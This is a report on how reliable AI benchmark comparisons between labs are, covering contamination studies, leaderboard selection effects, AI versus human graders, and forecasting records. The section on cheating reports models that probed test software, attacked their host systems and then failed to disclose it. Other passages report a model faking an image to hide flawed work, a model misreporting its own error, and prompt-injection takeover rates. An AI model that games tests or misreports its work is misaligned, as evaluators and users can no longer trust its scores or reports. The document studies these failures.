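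Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, carried out this check on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They paid people to write similar problems without using AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The final set, called GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

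The comparison works only if the new GSM1k problems are no harder than the old GSM8K ones. When people had to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, test-takers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

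The worst newer models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With 1,205 questions, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 1.3 points, so chance could explain a drop of one or two points but is unlikely to explain one that large. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

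So in 2024 contamination mainly inflated the followers' scores. A Mistral model that tied with a Claude model on GSM8K could have been several points behind it on problems that neither had seen. But the followers hadn't merely memorised answers, since Phi-2's score dropped 6% on the new problems and it still solved more than half of them.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think the model had become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones. The formula above predicts the same thing, so a strong model's small gap does not prove that its training data were clean.

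A 2026 check found much larger drops. Mercor, which supplies AI labs with expert-written data, wrote new tasks for 44 occupations in the style of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and kept them private.

| Model | Lab | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
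| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

On the public tasks, Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash score within a point of each other, so the three labs seem to have matched. On the private tasks, those models are five points apart, and Fable 5 moves from last place to first. These results are weaker evidence of contamination than GSM1k, because the private tasks may simply be harder. Harder tasks could easily lower every score by 13 points. They less obviously explain why Gemini's score fell twice as much as Fable 5's, although a harder test can also separate models that score about the same on an easier one.

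New questions can create a tie as well as break one. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* follows Artificial Analysis' index through the week after GPT-6 Astra came out. At first, Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61. Four days later, a revision to the index cut the lead to 57 to 55, and three days after that, another revision left both models at 53. The share of tests with hidden questions had risen from 20% to 45%, but Artificial Analysis had also removed GPQA Diamond and added a test of workflow automation, where Astra is strong. OpenAI matched Anthropic on this index within a week without either lab changing its model.

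### A software test that OpenAI stopped using

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep the sound ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests require a new function called "get_annotation". The description never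 mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. The remaining seven have various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark. If models could pass those only with inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be around 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. As labs approached the 84% limit, their scores would bunch together, as on any saturated benchmark.

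Some models did have information that the task descriptions left out. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had added a parameter of that name in about the right version. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the record had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. Earlier record-holders may have solved some of the same tasks, so memory need not account for the whole rise, but a 6.2-point advantage is large compared with the differences people were using to rank labs.

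OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to find out what each model had memorized, while a second AI judge checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced part of the problem and the exact fix. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word.

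OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting its own scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. The company published examples of what each model had memorized but not how many of the 500 tasks each had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorization from each lab's score to see which lab was ahead.

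The leading models appeared not to have seen the answers to GSM1k, but on SWE-bench Verified even the leading models had seen some of them. The first lab to reach a score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore have had as much help from seen answers as the labs that matched it.

### The best of many tries

Luck alone can make a first result misleading, even on a test with no faults that no model has seen. Suppose ten models each have a 50% chance of getting any question right, and all of them take a 100-question test. The standard error of each score is:

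√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The highest score among the ten models should therefore be about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%, although the model that gets it is no better than the others. Journalists would report a record of 58%. We would expect the same model to score 50% on a fresh test of the same difficulty.

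A record that is partly due to luck is also hard to match. A rival with the same true score of 50% has only about a 7% chance of reaching 58% in one run, and observers might conclude from its failure that the first lab is ahead. This effect tends to make followers look further behind than they are, which is the opposite of what contamination tends to do.

The size of the effect depends on the test and on how many models take it:

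| Identical models with a true score of 50% | Expected best score on 100 questions | Expected best score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

Real models differ in ability, so the best score reflects skill as well as luck. If true scores had an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten models would score about 67% on the 100-question test, on average, and that score would overstate its ability by 3 to 4 points. The calculation also treats each question as an independent matter of chance. If some questions are easy for all the models and others are too hard for all of them, luck affects the scores less.

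Labs can make the problem worse by trying many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LM Arena, had an undisclosed policy that let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

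In a simulation, a lab that tested ten versions raised its best rating by about 100 points, which could turn a follower into a leader. A gain that large requires versions that differ a good deal. If their ratings followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 65 points (100 divided by 1.54). The researchers then submitted several private versions to the real site and found that a lab can gain an advantage even with identical versions, because votes vary by chance.

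Picking the best of several versions gives users a better model if one version really is better and the lab releases it. The rating misleads to the extent that luck decided the choice, or when people compare it with the rating of a lab that tested only one version. The site calculates ratings on the assumption that its results are an unbiased sample, which is false when labs withhold the bad ones.

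Both problems can be fixed by testing the winning model again, on new questions or with new votes, and counting only the second score. Few record-holding models are retested this way before news of the record spreads.

### Professional work

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a computer can grade, but much paid work can't be graded that way. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they use for colleagues. A model's score is the share of those standards that its work meets, and only a score of 100% would make it acceptable to hand the task over to the model.

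In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so their similar benchmark results matched their similar performance at work. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also roughly tie on the index, but in November Hong reported an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

A model can score 65% and still make serious mistakes, because it may meet the easy requirements and fail the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a main finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models did better at well-defined work like coding than at work that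 takes judgement.

Hong's 17-point gap is an average over a handful of kinds of work at one small research organisation. If there were five kinds, as in October, the gap could come from a difference of 85 points on one kind and none on the others, or from 17 points on each. It is good evidence that two models with equal index scores can differ a lot in usefulness to a particular employer, but not that Fable 5.2 is more useful in general.

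GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on other tests of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which show Astra beating Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments. The two models were run with different settings, and the comparison covered 122 tasks for Astra but 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which another model had replaced Fable. OpenAI also says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on a set of legal assignments, where a submission scores zero on the main measure if it contains a serious factual error.

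*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Whether OpenAI has matched Anthropic at professional work therefore depends on the kind of work.

The choice of grader also matters. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, for which clients had paid a total of $144,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

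The organisers also tried AI judges, which would be much cheaper. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judges' scores were about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8 and almost three times too high for GPT-5.5. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of task AI agents are worst at.

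The AI judges did rank the models correctly, so their scores are still useful if the same judge grades every model. Comparing scores from different graders can mislead. An AI judge would have given GPT-5.5 about 18%, more than the human evaluators gave Fable 5, so OpenAI would have seemed to match Fable 5's result when it was still far behind.

### Points gained by cheating

In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated system. Finding the string proves that the model broke in only if there was no other way to get it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for the solution, attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer. AISI calls this cheating when the rules forbid it or it falls outside the task,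 whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose one model honestly solves 60% of the tasks on a test. Another honestly solves 40% and cheats successfully on a third of the rest, which adds 20 points. Both score 60%, but the second will do much worse wherever the loopholes are closed. Counting every attempt that involves cheating as a failure can instead make a model's score too low, because it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

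Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute reads its test records by hand before publishing, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results. It notes, however, that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked afterwards, models often failed to mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

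The security company Gray Swan compared how often models cheat across 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched in December 2026. Some of the figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Lab | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
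| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table gives a reason to check some scores more closely than others. If Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on a new test of agents, someone should read the records of Gemini's runs before treating the tie as a match in ability. The table's figures are not the shares of each model's benchmark points that come from cheating, because a model can cheat only where there is a loophole, and a well-built benchmark has few.

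Labs have a strong reason to make their models converge on right answers, because a mathematics problem usually has only one and every lab trains towards it. They have less reason to make their models behave alike. Whether a model takes a forbidden shortcut depends on what its training rewarded. If a lab rewards a model for passing a test without checking how it passed, the model can become both more capable and more inclined to cheat. AISI found no clear relationship across developers between how capable models were and how often they cheated, and it thinks the details of training largely determine the rate.

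Gray Swan's figures fit this, since Google appears both near the top of the table and at the bottom, but they don't prove it, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is also smaller and cheaper than the leading models. Among the four strongest models in the table, the rates range only from 0.8% to 8.0%. This could mean the leading labs are becoming alike in conduct too, perhaps because business customers won't tolerate agents that cheat.

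Good behavior in one respect is also a poor predictor of behavior in another. Gray Swan measured how often an attacker could take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it was reading. Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding about 2% of the time within 15 attempts. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, which had helped develop some of the tracker's tests.

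GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in the table, but Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That behaviour doesn't necessarily break any rule, so it might not be counted as cheating, but it could still raise scores on tests with AI graders.

### Whether these errors shrink as models improve

Someone who expects labs to catch up can accept all of this and still argue that it seldom matters for long. Such errors often shrink as models improve, and many early results that looked doubtful held up.

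There is good evidence for part of this reply. The strongest models lost little or nothing on GSM1k, and even the most contaminated models could solve new problems. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. Human evaluators judged the work, and there was no published answer key for a model to memorise. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a researcher tried to hand his own work to AI, which failed every task. By October 2026, Hong and colleagues had to drop a chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score down, so a flat average on such a test can hide progress.

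The best-known doubtful result that later proved sound is OpenAI's expensive 2024 record on ARC-AGI-1, which models on sale had matched within about a year. Rankings can also be right when errors distort the scores. The AI judges of freelance work put the models in the right order, and the corrections to FrontierMath raised the models' scores but barely changed their order.

But later success doesn't prove that the first score was accurate. If a model scores 58% by luck when its true level is 50%, the score overrates it, even if its successor's true level is 70% a year later. This hardly matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will be able to do a task at all, because a later model will soon have the ability. It matters much more to someone who has to decide now whether a cheaper rival can replace the leading model.

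Not every error shrinks over time. Contamination adds less to a score as a model approaches the maximum, but new and harder benchmarks keep moving models away from the maximum, and people had drawn wrong conclusions about the best models of early 2026 from their SWE-bench Verified scores. Luck inflates record scores more as more models compete, unless the tests also get longer. AISI saw no sign that more capable models cheat less, and it warns that they may cheat in ways that are harder for testers to detect.

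## How well benchmark results have been forecast

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June of each of the next four years, regardless of which lab's system achieved them. Most benchmark forecasts since then have also been about the best score from any lab. There is now a fair record of how well people predict the best scores, but almost none of how well they predict which labs will keep up with them.

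### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Two of Steinhardt's benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected records of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, but the actual records were 50.3% and 68%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025.

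A single release by one lab can determine whether a one-year forecast is too low or too high. Google's Minerva model set the MATH record on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

The forecasters still badly underestimated the pace of progress. Hypermind, the platform that ran the contest, limited how much uncertainty they could express, but a forecast made without that limit was little better. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would by then exceed the score Minerva reached in 2022. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the system, however, progress was somewhat slower than expected.

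Forecasts for the second year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' predictions for June 2023, when the MATH record was 69.6%. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the prediction site Metaculus were close to the actual results on both MATH and MMLU, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code. The contest's rules barred calculators, so that score would not have counted even if it had come in time.

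A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
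| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule benefited from the many questions on which little changed. It would have had almost no trend to extend on MATH in 2021, when the record was 6.9%.

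### Why low scores are hard to extrapolate

Ho and colleagues cite Owen's (2024) finding that language models' benchmark scores roughly follow an S-curve as training compute grows. A forecaster who knows the curve and how much compute labs will use can estimate a future score. But Owen also found that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows why. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, and another has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.083. A model with an ability of 125 scores 2.3% on both. A model with an ability of 130 scores 4.7% on the first and 3.4% on the second, a difference that chance could easily produce on a test of 200 questions. But a model with an ability of 155 would score 68% on the first and only 22% on the second. Someone who has seen only the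 early scores can't tell how quickly scores will rise as models improve.

A first result of 40% is therefore much more useful to a forecaster than one of 3%, unless the 40% came from luck or memorised answers.

### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which gave forecasters an unusual chance to react to a first result. The table compares the median answers with the best scores at the end of 2025, which come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include o3's. Metaculus' *AI survey* had only three or four forecasters per question.

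| Benchmark | Start | Survey median | Metaculus | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 72% | 88% | 77% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 25% | 60% | 52% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | – | 41% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

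These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it. The ranges were well calibrated, but this could partly be luck because hundreds of them were checked against only five results.

o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low, and afterwards it was about 10% too high. The first result made the forecasts more accurate, though people read slightly too much into it. Part of the reason may be that the 25% was OpenAI's own figure. In Epoch AI's tests o3 scored no more than about 19%.

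Some respondents underestimated results on Cybench because they expected labs to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to climb quickly towards a ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the questions had errors, so it doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's problems, so the forecast of 88% may have been higher than any model could reach without inside knowledge.

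Other forecasters expected even faster progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. One forecast collected in *2025 in AI predictions* was 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the record was 37.2%. People who followed AI closely underestimated progress in 2022, but by 2025 some of their forecasts were too high and others too low.

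### Forecasts for 2026

AI progress in 2026 has mostly been faster than expected. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. Its post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews those forecasts in mid-August. By then, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad and Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, but no AI had organised a wedding. Overall, the author judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted.

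Traders on the prediction site Manifold bet on whether the best FrontierMath scores would pass 80% in 2026, both on Tiers 1 to 3 and on Tier 4. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists the December 2025 records as 40.7% and 18.8%, respectively. By June, traders put the probability of each at about 99%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the corrected test that month, so those odds may reflect a known result more than foresight.

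Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of the 13 reasoning models that set new records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year and reaches 167.7 on 5 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.2 to 173.7 for the next record-setting model. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The line does not reach 174 until April 2027.

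Forecasts that assume 14 points a year should now allow for a faster pace, although one result at the edge of a 90% interval doesn't refute that trend, and the index changes slightly as new scores arrive.

### Forecasts that name a lab

The 13 resolved questions on AI test performance described above come from the 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey. None was about when a particular lab, or every leading lab, would reach a score. Such questions are harder to resolve because someone has to test each lab's models.

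The 2025 survey did name OpenAI in another set of questions, about whether the company would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, in April 2025, so nobody could settle that question.

A few forecasts concern a group of labs. Haigh predicts that open-weight models will have hacking ability comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's during 2027. In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. It counts this prediction as correct because DeepSeek's R1 beat o1 on two mathematics tests and SWE-bench Verified.

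However, R1 trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, and its ECI was three points lower. In Epoch AI's data, the first open-weight model to pass o1 on the ECI was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in July 2025. The prediction came true by either measure, but the two dates are six months apart.

The most precise forecast for named labs comes from scaling01, who in July 2026 projected when Moonshot and Z.ai would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model had no official ECI score, so scaling01 estimated it at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, and extended each lab's past trend to that level.

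| Trend | Points gained per year | Central date for reaching 161 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 13.8 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Best Chinese models together | – | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

The central dates can't all be right. If Moonshot reaches 161 in December, then the best Chinese model will also have reached it by December, rather than in March, as projected. The projections differ because scaling01 fitted the lines to different sets of models, and that choice alone moves the date by more than two months.

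The interval for Chinese models as a group also treats Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, and the lab intervals seem to do the same. At Moonshot's rate of progress, raising the target from 161 to 166 would add more than four months. The scale also shifted between July and September, raising the scores for Kimi K3 and Fable 5 by about two points each. Kimi K3 is therefore nearer to 161 than it seemed, but Mythos Preview's score would probably have risen too if Epoch AI had scored it.

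On 5 December, both intervals were open and neither central date had arrived. In Epoch AI's September data, Moonshot's best model was 3.7 points short of an ECI of 161, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was nine points short. Both labs have newer models, but these don't seem to have published ECI scores yet. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, tied Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If GLM-5.3 also matched Kimi K3 on the ECI, Z.ai would still be about four points short.

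Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it beat even GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which would suggest an ECI well above 161. But the published scores are 47 for K3.1 Pro and 57 for Astra, which is hard to reconcile with that report unless the comparison was with Astra at a weaker setting. In December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

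Both models came out before their lab's interval began. If K3.1 Pro scores 161 or more, Moonshot will have matched Mythos Preview before the interval. If it scores less, Moonshot must release another model that reaches 161 by 22 February for the forecast to be correct. The same applies to Z.ai, with a deadline of 21 April.

scaling01 also projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027 if both labs' trends continued. With K3.1 Pro still more than ten points behind the top closed models, this now looks unlikely. Part of the reason is that Anthropic has improved so quickly. scaling01 had estimated its pace at 25 ECI points a year. Extending that pace from Fable 5's score in June gives about 173 for early November, close to the 174 that Fable 5.2 achieved and better than the forecast from the shared trend. This is only one case, but it suggests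 that a lab's own trend can contain information that the average for all labs hides.

### A worked forecast

This illustration goes from a first result to dates for other labs. The benchmark and the labs are invented, and the pace of 14 points a year is Epoch AI's. The benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, and the leader has just scored 40%. Rearranging the ECI formula turns a score p into an ability:

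ability = 150 + ln(p/(1 − p)) / 0.15

A score of 40% corresponds to an ability of 147.3, and 90% to 164.6, so the leader has to gain about 17.3 points to go from 40% to 90%. At 14 points a year, that takes 15 months. A lab that follows the same path four months later reaches 90% in 19 months. If another lab is also four months behind, and performs on this kind of task like a model with five points less general ability, it needs five more points, which adds just over four months, for a total of about 23.

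The next table shows how halving or doubling one assumption at a time changes the 23-month figure. The lag is four months unless a row lists a different value.

| Assumption | Months if halved | Months if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of 14 points a year | 42 | 14 |
| Slope of 0.15 | 38 | 16 |
| Weakness of 5 points | 21 | 27 |
| Lag of 4 months | 21 | 27 |

The pace affects the date most, followed by the slope. Raising the lag from four months to seven, the top of AISI's range for open-weight models in hacking, adds only three months, although people argue mostly about the lag. The benchmark's difficulty has no effect here, because the leader's score already determines the gap between the leader's ability and that difficulty. Luck in the first result has little effect. On a 100-question test, an error of one standard error in the leader's 40% score moves the date by just over a month.

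The calculation assumes that the follower improves as fast as the leader. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it needs 32 months instead of 23. The follower also can't reach 90% until it releases a good enough model, so with six months between releases, it may get there up to six months after its trend line crosses 90%.

A new training method could let models reach a score much earlier than forecast. Before reasoning models, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year. If that trend had continued, Epoch AI's line for those older models would have reached 150 in mid-2027. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, nearly two years earlier. If only one lab has the new method, that lab's expected date immediately becomes earlier, while the other labs' dates depend on how soon they can reproduce the method.

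The forecast is too optimistic if a lab runs out of money, loses access to chips or stops building large models. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance per year of dropping out. A lab that needs 23 months to reach 90% then has about an 82% chance of lasting that long. If ten such labs face this risk independently, the chance that all ten last that long is about 13%. A forecaster could therefore be right about how long a typical lab takes and still be wrong that every lab will reach 90%.
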